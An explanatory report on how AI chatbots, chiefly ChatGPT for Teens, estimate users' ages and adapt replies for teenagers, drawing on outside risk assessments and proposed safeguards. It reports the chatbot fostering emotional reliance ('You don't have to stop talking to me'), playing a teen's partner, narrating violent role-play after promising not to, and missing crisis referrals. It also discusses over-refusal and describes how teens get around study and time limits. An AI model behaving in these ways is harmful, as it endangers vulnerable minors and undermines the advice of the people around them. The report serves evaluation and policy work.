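### Why the account can stay adult when the model knows the age

A chatbot's language model writes each reply from the text it is given, which includes the current conversation and sometimes notes saved from earlier ones. If that text contains "I'm 13", the model can write a reply that suits a 13-year-old. The user's age category, however, is stored in the account's records, which other software maintains. The conversation doesn't change that category unless the company has connected the two, for example with a command the model can use to report an age or a second model that searches chats for stated ages.

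OpenAI has not explained in detail how its systems exchange this information. Its answer to the test implies that an age stated in a chat counts as at most one signal. A parent who sees a reply that mentions the child's age could easily conclude that the teen protections are on. The Youth AI Safety Institute rightly calls this a risk.

A single sentence is a weak basis for switching an account to youth mode. Adults type "I'm 13" as a joke or while playing a character. A teacher may phrase a question as a pupil would, and a father may paste in his daughter's question. Someone could also falsely claim to be a child on a friend's phone to get the friend's account restricted.

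The service described earlier has 900,000 adults and 32,000 minors who claim to be adults. If 20% of these minors and 1% of the adults wrote at some point that they were under 18 (both rates are invented), the statement would appear in the accounts of 6,400 minors and 9,000 adults. A rule that switched every such account to youth mode would therefore affect more adults than minors.

Now suppose the service switches an account only if the user also regularly asks for help with middle-school homework, as half of these minors but only 5% of the adults do. If the two clues are independent, 3,200 minors and 450 adults meet both conditions, so 88% of the switched accounts belong to minors. In reality the clues overlap, since a teacher might do both. The rule now misses half of the minors who had stated their age, so the service would want to use other combinations of clues as well.

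OpenAI is therefore right to want more than one signal, but the testers gave many, repeatedly, for a week. Its explanation is a weaker justification for leaving these accounts in the adult version for up to two weeks than for ignoring one remark. A teenager whose account does switch might also open a new one and start the wait again.

When a user says they are under 18, a company can immediately apply stricter rules to the rest of that conversation and gather more evidence before changing the account's age category. If the user turns out to be an adult, such as a novelist writing in a child's voice, the mistake affects only that conversation.

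### The privacy objection

Most accounts the service analyses belong to adults who gave their real age and did nothing to prompt an inquiry. Their chats may cover illness, religion or a failing marriage, and some people will object to software searching these chats for signs that the user is a minor, even if no employee reads them.

The Age Check Certification Scheme worried most about inferring age from an account's activity over time, because a company can build a lasting profile and reuse it for other purposes. It preferred checks that use data from a single session and then discard it, and six of the nine providers in its trial kept no raw data. ChatGPT's method relies on patterns of use over time, so it is the kind that worried the scheme more.

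Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can verify it with Persona, if that option is available to them, but they then have to provide a selfie or a document. They can also object by email.

The alternatives, asking every user for a document or trusting the birth date they type, have the drawbacks described earlier. But age prediction creates new information about each user, a guess at their age that may be wrong.

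On balance, predicting age from chats is easier to defend on a service that already keeps them, as ChatGPT does, than on one that would have to start keeping them for this purpose. The company should store only the resulting age category and not use the underlying profile for anything else. But whether profiling every adult is justified depends on how many children it protects, and users and regulators can't judge that without published error rates.

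## How AI assistants change their behaviour for teenagers, and what tests found

After a company classifies an account as under 18, it still has to make the assistant answer differently than it would for an adult. The company can't approve every reply in advance, as it could with the videos in a small catalogue, so it has to train and instruct the model beforehand. Even then, the model may give different answers to the same message on different days.

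Harm can also build up over a conversation. A 15-year-old might ask how many calories an apple has, then how much a runner should eat, then how to skip dinner without her parents noticing. Only the last question is alarming by itself, so a filter that reads one message at a time would allow the first two. The model reads the whole conversation, so it has a better chance of recognising the pattern. But models can become less reliable as conversations get longer, as Common Sense Media warned after an earlier assessment of ChatGPT.

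OpenAI's own tests show the same risk. *GPT-5.6* (2026) is OpenAI's system card, or safety-test report, for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults on 6 August. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of messages from one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous default. If each Sol reply independently had a 9.9% chance of breaking the policies, about 65% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one violation, compared with 29% at the previous default's rate.

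Real replies aren't independent, so the bad ones probably cluster in fewer conversations. OpenAI also designed the simulated users to be difficult, and it saw no such increase when it tried the model on real users.

### The layers of ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens runs on the same models as the adult version. Constantin describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds.

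Its rules come from the under-18 section of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI published this section in December 2025, after the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, and updated it for the August 2026 launch. Under the updated rules, the model shouldn't suggest that it has personal feelings for a teenager or claim to be conscious. It also shouldn't take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if the scene is not graphic.

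A written rule has no effect until OpenAI builds it into one of the layers below. Some entries in the second column are inferences from what each layer does.

| Layer | What it receives | What it decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The conversation and the user's age category | What to refuse and how to word the reply | Situations unlike the training examples |
| Added instructions | The age category | Which extra rules the model reads before it replies | Cases where the model doesn't follow them |
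| Classifiers | Messages and replies, sometimes with signals from earlier chats | Whether to limit sensitive content | Harm expressed in harmless words |
| Feature settings | The age category, the time, the length of a chat | Study tools, break reminders, whether to show ads | Use that doesn't trigger the feature |
| Parental controls and alerts | A link to a parent's account and flags from the teenager's chats | When ChatGPT is available and whether to notify the parent | Teenagers with no linked parent, and crises that nothing flags |

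If a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT to play her boyfriend, the model's training and instructions should make it decline. If it agrees anyway, a classifier may catch an explicit reply, but probably not one such as "I missed you today", which contains no sensitive words. A parental alert won't help either, because OpenAI designed the alerts for dangers such as suicide.

The feature settings are simpler because most of them don't depend on judging a reply. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists several: teenagers get no ads, the ChatGPT Atlas browser hides explicit links from them, and adults can't start private conversations with them on OpenAI's video service Sora. The test of ChatGPT for Teens found no ads on free accounts for 13-year-olds, but ChatGPT often recommended products to them in its replies, with photos, prices and links.

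Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also turn off voice conversations, memory, image generation and the use of chats for training, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time, though the parent is then told.

All these layers use a single under-18 category. Testers detected no difference between the replies to accounts registered as 13 and those registered as 17. OpenAI therefore has to choose rules that are either loose for a 13-year-old or strict for a 17-year-old.

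### Replies to teenagers in a crisis

The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August, then repeated the prompts after the launch, between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, the worst of its five ratings.

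Before the tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent these 201 prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply contained.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
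| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the fourth row. The share missed rose from 23% before the launch to 26% after it, but that is a difference of only about six prompts and could easily be chance. Hotline mentions fell by about 20 prompts, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the replies were independent. So ChatGPT suggested some kind of outside help about as often as before, but it suggested a trusted adult more often and a hotline or a doctor less often.

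Whether this is worse depends on the teenager. The institute didn't count a trusted adult as a crisis resource, so it marked a reply that only told a girl to wake her mother as a miss. That is good advice for many 13-year-olds, but poor advice for a girl whose mother is the problem, who needs the hotline most.

Constantin also reports large changes by topic that don't show in the averages. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 64% to 32% on psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm, they fell from 88% to 77%, while the share of replies with any resource stayed at 88%. These large swings in opposite directions look more like a change in how the model treats particular topics than random variation.

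That 88% is below the institute's minimum. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a threshold of 95% for detecting clear crisis disclosures, because a miss can be fatal. This is a reasonable demand, but it needs a matching limit on false alarms. An assistant could score 100% by adding a hotline to every reply, and teenagers would soon stop reading it. ChatGPT already shows some of this problem. None of the 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, yet 27 replies gave one. That is 90%, more than the 74% on prompts that did warrant one. (Some of these were probably harmless, if the institute counted advice to see a doctor as it did elsewhere.)

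The clinical reviewers thought much of the advice itself was sound. In one conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum number of calories, recognised signs of physical danger, and repeatedly told the teenager to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

The replies were also about half as long as before, which should make them easier to read, but they used longer words. On the matched mental health prompts, the average reading level rose from US grade 8.1 to 9.7, about two years above most 13-year-olds. The formula behind these grades uses only sentence length and syllable counts, so the word "paediatrician" raises the grade even though most teenagers know it. But at least one reply did use a difficult word, giving a 13-year-old the term "phantosmia".

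The drop in questions matters more. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, 13% of replies did. Without asking, ChatGPT can't tell a teenager who is sad from one who has already taken pills, and the two need different replies.

The systems that ask ChatGPT users for feedback also seemed not to use the danger signs in a conversation. ChatGPT asked a tester who described hearing voices and four days without sleep which of two replies they preferred. In another conversation, an hour into a chat about disordered eating, it asked for a rating on the App Store. The same kind of coverage gap left TikTok's search without the feed's protections.

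### Whether the teen mode caused the changes

A before-and-after test can show that ChatGPT's replies changed, but not that the teen mode caused the change. The institute acknowledges this limitation, and OpenAI's release dates make it a serious one.

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, so the last 12 of the 36 days in the "before" period came after the switch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and OpenAI added two more GPT-6 models to it on 22 September. Both dates fall in the "after" period. The institute may therefore have compared a mixture of older models with a mixture of newer ones.

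At least one of the changes, shorter answers, probably began before the teen mode. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations for testing models that is unrelated to the teen mode or teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters. That is 21% shorter than the 1,922-character average for GPT-5.5, the model it replaced.

The institute could have separated the two causes by sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods. If hotline mentions had stayed the same for adults, the teen mode would be the likely cause of the ten-point fall for teenagers. An equal fall for adults would have meant that the teen mode had no visible effect on hotline mentions.

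The September figures describe what a teenager's account received at the time, whichever model wrote the replies, and that matters more to a parent than the cause. The figures are weaker evidence that Teen mode itself made ChatGPT worse, which is how readers could take Fowler's conclusion that it performed worse on several measures "after Teen mode arrived".

OpenAI disputes the crisis figures too. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s. Both sides could be right, because the number of hotlines displayed can rise when more teenagers talk about a crisis, even if ChatGPT names one in a smaller share of those conversations. To answer the institute's finding, OpenAI would have to publish that share and how it decides which conversations count.

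The results are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the testers' judgement, and the institute didn't calculate how often the testers agreed with each other. The institute's ties to OpenAI are a weaker reason for doubt. OpenAI provided funding, and Common Sense Media announced in January 2026 that it was working with OpenAI on a youth AI measure. These ties could have made the institute lenient, but it gave its worst rating and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

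### Parental alerts

OpenAI promises to notify a linked parent when its systems flag a "high-risk" situation, such as a conversation about suicide or self-harm. It announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August, but they only started working on 10 September.

To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before the first chat. They posed as four teenagers aged 13 to 17, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations were all explicit and lasted from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

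Four alerts did arrive during the longer tests, which ran for weeks. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts, of which 541 warranted a crisis resource. The parent got two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, of which 251 warranted a resource, and the parent got two alerts within an hour of testing on those topics. These two alerts didn't give the time of the conversation and weren't repeated as the conversations continued.

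The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year might mention suicide for the first time without triggering an alert. But the accounts that triggered alerts had also been linked for much longer than the new accounts, and the one behind the two later alerts was paid, while all the new ones were free. A fairer test would be to link an account for a month, use it only for homework, and then disclose a crisis.

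OpenAI says the accounts hadn't finished linking. It told the institute that linking takes about three hours, and then added the requirement to its help page. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, but didn't say how many.

The result would survive the loss of many accounts. Suppose only six had been linked for long enough. If the true chance of an alert were 40%, the chance of seeing none in six conversations would be

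0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047, or about 5%.

Even six accounts that produced no alert would therefore make it unlikely that alerts reach parents in most such conversations. Only two usable accounts would show very little. However many accounts were usable, a parent who links an account because of a crisis that evening has no working alerts for the first three hours. Parents had no way of knowing this until OpenAI updated its help page.

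A fast, automatic alert to a parent could put some teenagers in danger. One of the four invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would hurt her if it contacted him. This is a good reason to let some teenagers name a different adult, but it doesn't justify alerting no one in the other three cases. According to the institute, some AI mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

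### Study Hours, Quiet Hours and break reminders

ChatGPT's study mode is meant to guide students with hints and questions instead of giving them the answer. A parent whose account is linked to the teenager's can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in this mode. ChatGPT does this by putting "@study" in front of the teenager's message. A teenager who deletes it gets the ordinary chatbot, which completed every assignment in the test.

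When a teenager asked for a finished assignment, ChatGPT often showed a menu with the option "Show me the answer". This option appeared in 43% of replies to a 13-year-old's account during Study Hours and in 90% of replies to a 17-year-old's account in Study mode. In 80 runs with Study mode off, ChatGPT suggested Study mode 91% of the time, but then did the homework in every run. Before the launch, it did the homework in about 80% of runs.

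OpenAI told Fried that the exit is intentional, because education experts and teenagers had favoured a flexible tool over a hard lock. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), describes Study Hours as times when Study mode is "on by default". A motivated student may well benefit from this default, but a parent who schedules Study Hours from 5 to 7 p.m. because a child copies homework will probably assume that the child can't leave Study mode during that time.

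During Quiet Hours, a teenager can't use ChatGPT at all, but she can get around this by changing the time zone on her phone. OpenAI could prevent this by using the parent's time zone and the clock on its own servers.

Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. Three-hour sessions with almost 400 prompts produced none, because the testers kept opening new chats. A reminder based on total time in the app would cover both long chats and long sessions split across chats.

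### Friendship, romance and role-play

In the test, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It was less consistent when a message only implied a relationship. Testers wrote "Are you cheating on me?" and asked whether it had seen any attractive men at the gym, and ChatGPT answered as their partner.

ChatGPT's failures were clearer in violent role-play. When asked to role-play a shooting at a carnival, it said it would keep the violence non-graphic, then narrated the scene as a father protecting his daughter. The updated rules forbid first-person violent role-play even when it is non-graphic, so offering a non-graphic version already broke them. In another scene, it refused and then began the story in the next sentence.

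The institute also sent 168 prompts about everyday life and friendship from accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. The replies were mostly the same before and after the launch, some almost word for word. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and told a tester that it liked their chats. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult when another person was the possible danger, but rarely when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

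When a chatbot says its favourite colour is "deep blue", this is harmless pretence that most teenagers understand. The reply to the girl whose friends were concerned is more worrying because it weakens advice from people who know her.

ChatGPT for Teens also lets teenagers make it more "friendly", "warm" and "enthusiastic". In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for the institute at launch, Torney and Radesky suggest that this may conflict with the rule against implied feelings. The later assessment did not test these settings, so teenagers who use them may get more friend-like replies than the testers saw.

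### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI published its first tests of under-18 behaviour on 6 August, less than two weeks before the launch. The tests use difficult conversations based on real ones, and a score of 1 means every reply met the standard for teenagers.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
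| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. By then, OpenAI had built the under-18 rules into the main stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour.

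The self-harm score of 0.987 can be consistent with an outside test in which 12% of replies about suicide and self-harm offered no crisis resource, because the two tests measure different mistakes. OpenAI's main safety tests check whether a reply contains something its policies forbid. Language models do the grading, according to an earlier OpenAI system card. The institute checked whether a reply contained something the teenager needed. If a girl writes that she can't see the point of anything any more, the reply "That sounds really hard, and I'm glad you told me" contains nothing forbidden but doesn't give her anyone to call.

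The institute largely agrees with OpenAI about the mistake that OpenAI measures. The institute's testers found that ChatGPT generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating. The two organisations disagree mostly about what ChatGPT leaves out.

OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance may also reflect older rules. The August system card links to the December 2025 version of the Model Spec, but the stricter language about feelings and consciousness came with the launch. A reply such as "I like that we can jump from random questions to science" may have been allowed under the old rules but not the new ones.

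A model's score covers only its replies. Parental alerts, Study Hours and age prediction can all fail even when every reply meets the standard. A teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult, like the testers whose accounts never switched to the teen version, may not get the replies that OpenAI scored.

The August model still fell short in about one in five of the difficult eating disorder cases. OpenAI reports that none of the differences from the GPT-5.5 models were statistically significant, even though this score rose from 0.635 to 0.808. With an ordinary test and independent cases, a gap that large would be insignificant only if the set had fewer than about 50 cases. If the set was that small, the scores are rough estimates, and small changes between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

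OpenAI warns that its results don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because it picked hard cases. The institute's 26% doesn't estimate this either, because it is a residual rate only for messages that psychiatrists considered a crisis.

### Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI

Other chatbots share ChatGPT's weakness at recognising less obvious crises. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) published results from testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine. All four had improved at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm, but they consistently failed to recognise other conditions that affect young people. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated this use of chatbots an unacceptable risk for teenagers.

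Explicit statements are the easiest for every layer to catch. The word "suicide" can trigger a classifier, an instruction or a trained response. A teenager who is becoming manic may write only that she has slept three hours a night all week and feels fantastic. To recognise the warning sign, an assistant has to connect that message with her others, but a model trained to be encouraging may congratulate her instead.

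The Youth AI Safety Institute gives Gemini's teen and under-13 versions an overall rating of high risk, and Meta AI an overall rating of unacceptable risk. In January 2026, Common Sense Media judged xAI's chatbot, Grok, unsafe for teenagers.

These labels are a poor basis for ranking the products because they combine how severe a harm is with how likely it is, and the tests behind them have changed. Common Sense Media was rating ChatGPT a "moderate risk" when the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that it gave dangerous advice to supposed teenagers, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. The rating rose to high in October 2025 and to unacceptable a year later, while OpenAI was adding protections. The institute says that it expanded its tests between the last two ratings and that the increase doesn't measure a change in the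 product.

Companies also test each other's assistants. Contractors for Meta reportedly used fake teen accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). Sending identical prompts to several products in the same week would give a much better comparison than ratings given months apart, though a competitor is not a neutral tester.

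Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, a different solution that is closer to TikTok's under-13 mode. Without these conversations, it doesn't need a classifier to detect drift towards self-harm or romance. But a general assistant would lose much more by doing the same, because homework help and health questions are open-ended conversations too.

### The cost of restricting too much

The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access to ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work. The case for this is that some failures are irreversible, and that even a small failure rate affects many children when so many teenagers use the product. In the institute's own survey, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds named ChatGPT as a chatbot they had used.

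The case against it depends on what those teenagers would do instead. Some would ask a parent or a doctor, which would usually be better. Others would ask nobody, or choose another product. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* reports that one alternative, the popular AI therapy app Wysa, failed to recognise signs of psychiatric emergencies. Two others, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the tests, and their users received no warning or referral elsewhere.

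Suppose ChatGPT fails to offer a crisis resource in 26% of crisis conversations, and a less protected chatbot fails in 60% (an invented figure). If ChatGPT excluded teenagers and more than 43% of these conversations moved to the other chatbot, more of them would end without a resource than before, since 0.43 × 60% ≈ 26%. This calculation favours the ban because it assumes that everyone who doesn't move gets proper help. If many of them told nobody, the ban would do harm even if a smaller share moved.

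Some teenagers would also stay on ChatGPT by registering as adults. The institute says OpenAI should treat everyone as a minor until they prove they are an adult. That would close this loophole, but every adult would have to prove their age or lose access.

Restricting topics instead of access can keep teenagers from advice they need. A 15-year-old may ask an assistant about contraception, a missed period or being gay because she can't ask anyone at home. If it refuses, she may turn to a forum with worse answers. Instagram's filter once caused a similar problem by hiding safe LGBTQ+ posts from teenagers. ChatGPT for Teens seems to have avoided the worst of this, as the institute found its advice on puberty, coming out and family conflict generally appropriate for the age group.

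These tests don't show how often the teen version refuses a reasonable question, because the institute published rates for missing referrals but not for unnecessary refusals. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals and reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but it doesn't give a separate figure for teen accounts. Without one, a company could improve every under-18 safety score by making the assistant less useful to teenagers.

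The better replies in the tests show that an assistant can withhold harmful information and still help. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for a minimum number of calories, ChatGPT withheld the number but explained why her symptoms were dangerous and whom she should tell. A flat refusal would have scored just as well on a test that checks only for forbidden content, but it wouldn't have explained the danger.

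## Enforcing and testing age-specific behaviour in an AI assistant

A model that answers 13-year-olds well helps them only if the assistant treats them as 13-year-olds. The company also has to apply the protections in every feature, correct its mistakes about users' ages and show outsiders that the system works.

California turned much of this into law on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. It covers "companion chatbots" (CalMatters, 2026, *SB 1119*), which state law defines broadly enough that general assistants such as ChatGPT probably count. Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027.

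The design below has five parts. For each part, a company has adopted some version of it or a lawmaker or standards body has proposed one. None of the assistants described so far has all five.

### One age category for every feature

The assistant stores one age category for each account, and every system uses it: the model's instructions, the classifiers, web search, image generation, voice, memory and ads. This prevents gaps like the one between TikTok's feed and its search. A feature that receives no category should treat the user as a minor, so that an engineer's oversight leads to complaints from adults instead of harm to children.

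OpenAI already varies several features by age. On Sora, it doesn't recommend teenagers' accounts to adults, and infinite scroll is off by default for teenagers. But ChatGPT's Health feature, which can connect to a user's medical records, is on by default for eligible teenagers in the United States, though a linked parent can turn it off. So even if every feature receives the user's age category, someone still has to choose a sensible rule for each one.

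The main drawback of a single under-18 category is that one mistake about a user's age affects everything. The category is also crude. *Guidelines for providing generative artificial intelligence services to minors* (2025), a voluntary standard from the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body, recommends matching content to age bands divided at 3, 8, 12, 16 and 18. The standard, which took effect on 1 December 2025, also advises against generative AI in voice-controlled devices made for children under eight. Narrower bands fit children better but need more accurate ages, and a face scan can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

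Adam's Law sets several defaults for minors that only a parent can change. The chatbot may not carry earlier conversations over into new ones, with some flexibility for those aged 16 and 17. It may not send push notifications. A session can last one hour, and total use of the operator's chatbots is limited to two hours a day. Unlike ChatGPT's break reminders, a daily total keeps counting when a teenager opens a new chat. (The Chinese guidelines address a similar trick by recommending that a phone in minor mode not let the child change its date and time.)

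The law's ban on memory exempts information needed for the child's safety, so an assistant can keep a record that a girl mentioned suicide without keeping what she said about her friends. Without this exemption, the ban could have made it harder to notice a crisis that builds up over several days.

These defaults will matter more than the controls that parents can adjust, because few parents use them. The California State Assembly quotes 2024 figures showing that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent who used the monitoring tools. However, the defaults disadvantage older teenagers. A 17-year-old with no linked parent can't get a third hour, even the night before an exam.

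### An "uncertain" category

An assistant with only two age categories has to treat every user as an adult or a minor, however weak the evidence. A third category, "uncertain", could hold new accounts with only a typed birth date and accounts whose signals conflict. In 2025, OpenAI promised a stricter approach, giving the under-18 version to anyone whose age was in doubt, but it later adopted milder interim protections.

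A company whose classifier gives each account a score can create this category with two cut-offs. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, accounts above the higher cut-off, which missed 12% of the minors, would get the teen version. Accounts between that and the lower cut-off, which missed 5%, would be labelled uncertain. This group would include 7,000 minors and 63,000 adults.

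Nine in ten users in this category are adults, so its restrictions should place little burden on them. Few adults would object to an assistant that shows no ads, declines romantic role-play, gives no instructions for extreme diets and mentions a crisis line when someone talks about suicide, but many would object if it refused to discuss contraception or stopped working after two hours.

### When a user states an age in the chat

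If a user writes "I'm 13", the assistant can protect them in that conversation before the company decides what to do about the account. The model, or a classifier that reads the chat, reports the statement to the system that stores age categories. That system applies the teen rules to the conversation and marks the user's age as uncertain. The company then reviews the other evidence within a fixed time, such as three days. It can move the account to the teen category, ask the user for proof or restore the old category.

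In the switching test, this rule would have given the testers teen protections as soon as they stated their age.

A statement of age is credible if the user is talking about herself and the rest of the conversation fits. "I'm 13 and my mum has to sign the camp form" qualifies, but a line of dialogue in a short story doesn't. Such a statement should be able to turn the protection on but not off. If the assistant refuses a request and the user adds "just kidding, I'm 25", she has given no real evidence of being an adult, so the protection should stay on until the review.

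This approach causes adults some inconvenience and requires a lot of manual review. Checking the 15,400 accounts in the earlier invented example would take people about 510 hours at two minutes per account, so a company would probably automate the clear cases.

Anthropic reviews accounts whose users say they are under 18. Confirmed minors lose their accounts instead of moving to a teen version. China's draft rules of December 2025 would require some chatbots to move likely minors to a minor mode. Adam's Law doesn't prescribe a procedure, but it will require operators that admit minors to publish how they identify likely children and what they do next.

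### Stronger proof for riskier features

A company can accept weak evidence of age for ordinary chat, such as help with fractions, and ask for a face scan or a document only when a user wants something that could seriously harm a child, such as erotic role-play. Most adults then don't have to prove their age, and there are fewer documents to steal, but some minors will get everyday answers from the ordinary version.

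California's Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022 follows a similar principle. A business must either estimate children's ages with a certainty that suits the risks of its data practices or give everyone the protections meant for children, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1043*. Courts have blocked parts of the Design Code but have let its age estimation provisions take effect. The Chinese guidelines recommend limiting minors' access to AI companions and to tools for building personal AI agents, even outside the minor mode.

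Technical standards could help define how certain an assistant must be of a user's age before offering each feature. *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies* (Allen, McColl and colleagues, 2023), a study commissioned by Britain's data protection and communications regulators, explored four levels of confidence based on a draft ISO/IEC standard: basic (90% accuracy), standard (99%), enhanced (99.9%) and strict (99.99%). An assistant might require the basic level for ordinary chat and the enhanced level for erotic role-play.

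Overall accuracy is a poor basis for these levels, however, because it depends on the mix of users. If 10% of users are minors, a check that classifies everyone as an adult is right 90% of the time and reaches the basic level. With the same users, a check that recognises every adult but misses one minor in ten is 99% accurate and reaches the standard level. Allen and colleagues described the levels as illustrative and recommended also publishing the separate error rates and whether errors fall equally on different groups. For an assistant, the share of missed minors would be a better main figure to report.

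The engineering association IEEE has had a standard for online age verification, IEEE 2089.1, since 2024. Standards of this kind cover how well a company establishes a user's age, so meeting one doesn't show whether the assistant then adapts its behaviour to that age.

### An appeal for adults

Any system that protects users whose age is uncertain will restrict some adults, who need a quick way to lift the restrictions. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces age prediction for ChatGPT safety controls* (2026) describes a "Verify age" option in ChatGPT's settings that starts a selfie check. A good appeal process would offer more than one method, set a deadline for the decision and delete the images afterwards. Successful appeals also help the company by identifying adults the classifier misjudged.

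A minor can appeal with an older brother's selfie, so a successful appeal shouldn't end all later checks, as it does on ChatGPT. If an account verified as a 30-year-old's is used for months of seventh-grade homework, the company should be able to ask for proof of age again. But it should need stronger evidence that the user is a minor than it did the first time, because the account may belong to a teacher or to a parent who helps with homework.

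### How much each step reduces exposure

The exposure formula from the first section can compare these measures. Suppose that an assistant misses 12% of minors, the share reported for ChatGPT. Suppose also that 5% of the ordinary version's replies to minors break the youth standard and that 1% of the teen version's replies do (both figures are invented). Then

E = 0.12 × 5% + 0.88 × 1% = 0.60% + 0.88% = 1.48%.

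Minors whom the system fails to identify make up 12% of all minors but receive about 41% of the harmful replies. Even if the teen version never gave a harmful reply, minors' exposure to harmful replies would still be 0.6%.

| Change | Exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 1.48% |
| Halve the teen version's harmful replies, to 0.5% | 1.04% |
| Halve the ordinary version's harmful replies, to 2.5% | 1.18% |
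| Halve the share of missed minors, to 6% | 1.24% |
| Move 7% of minors from "missed" to "uncertain", where 2% of replies are harmful | 1.27% |

Improving the teen version helps most in this example because 88% of minors use it, but this changes for harms that the teen version already blocks well. If it gave sexual replies only 0.01% of the time, compared with 1% in the ordinary version, missed minors would receive about 93% of the sexual replies, and further work on the teen version would achieve almost nothing. A company should do this calculation separately for each kind of harm.

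### Three alternatives to a teen version

A company could give everyone the teen version, so that no minor would get the adult version by mistake. Minors' exposure would then be 1% however inaccurate the age checks were, and nobody would have to show a document. Adam's Law allows this, because it requires an operator either to determine users' ages, starting with the age signal from the phone or app store, or to apply the children's protections to all users.

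An operator that gives every user the protections meant for children must also apply the time limits and the ban on memory to each user until it knows that the user is not a child. Few companies would accept a two-hour daily limit on a tool that many adults use for work, so in practice the law encourages them to check ages.

A separate product for minors is easier to test, because its makers can leave out memory, companions and open web search, but it is hard to get children to use it. In a 2019 survey cited by the California State Assembly, 23% of 8- to 12-year-olds said they used YouTube Kids, while 76% used ordinary YouTube. Suppose a separate assistant gave harmful replies 0.1% of the time but attracted 23% of minors' use, and the rest stayed on an ordinary version with a 5% rate. About 3.9% of all replies to minors would then be harmful. A separate product probably makes most sense for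 young children whose parents choose their apps, alongside a teen version for older ones.

The third option is an adults-only service, like Claude. Under Adam's Law, a company that excludes minors avoids most duties, but it must still determine users' ages and publish a general description of how it does so. Any minor who gets in receives the adult version. With the figures above, 12% of minors would get in and see harmful replies at a rate of 5%.

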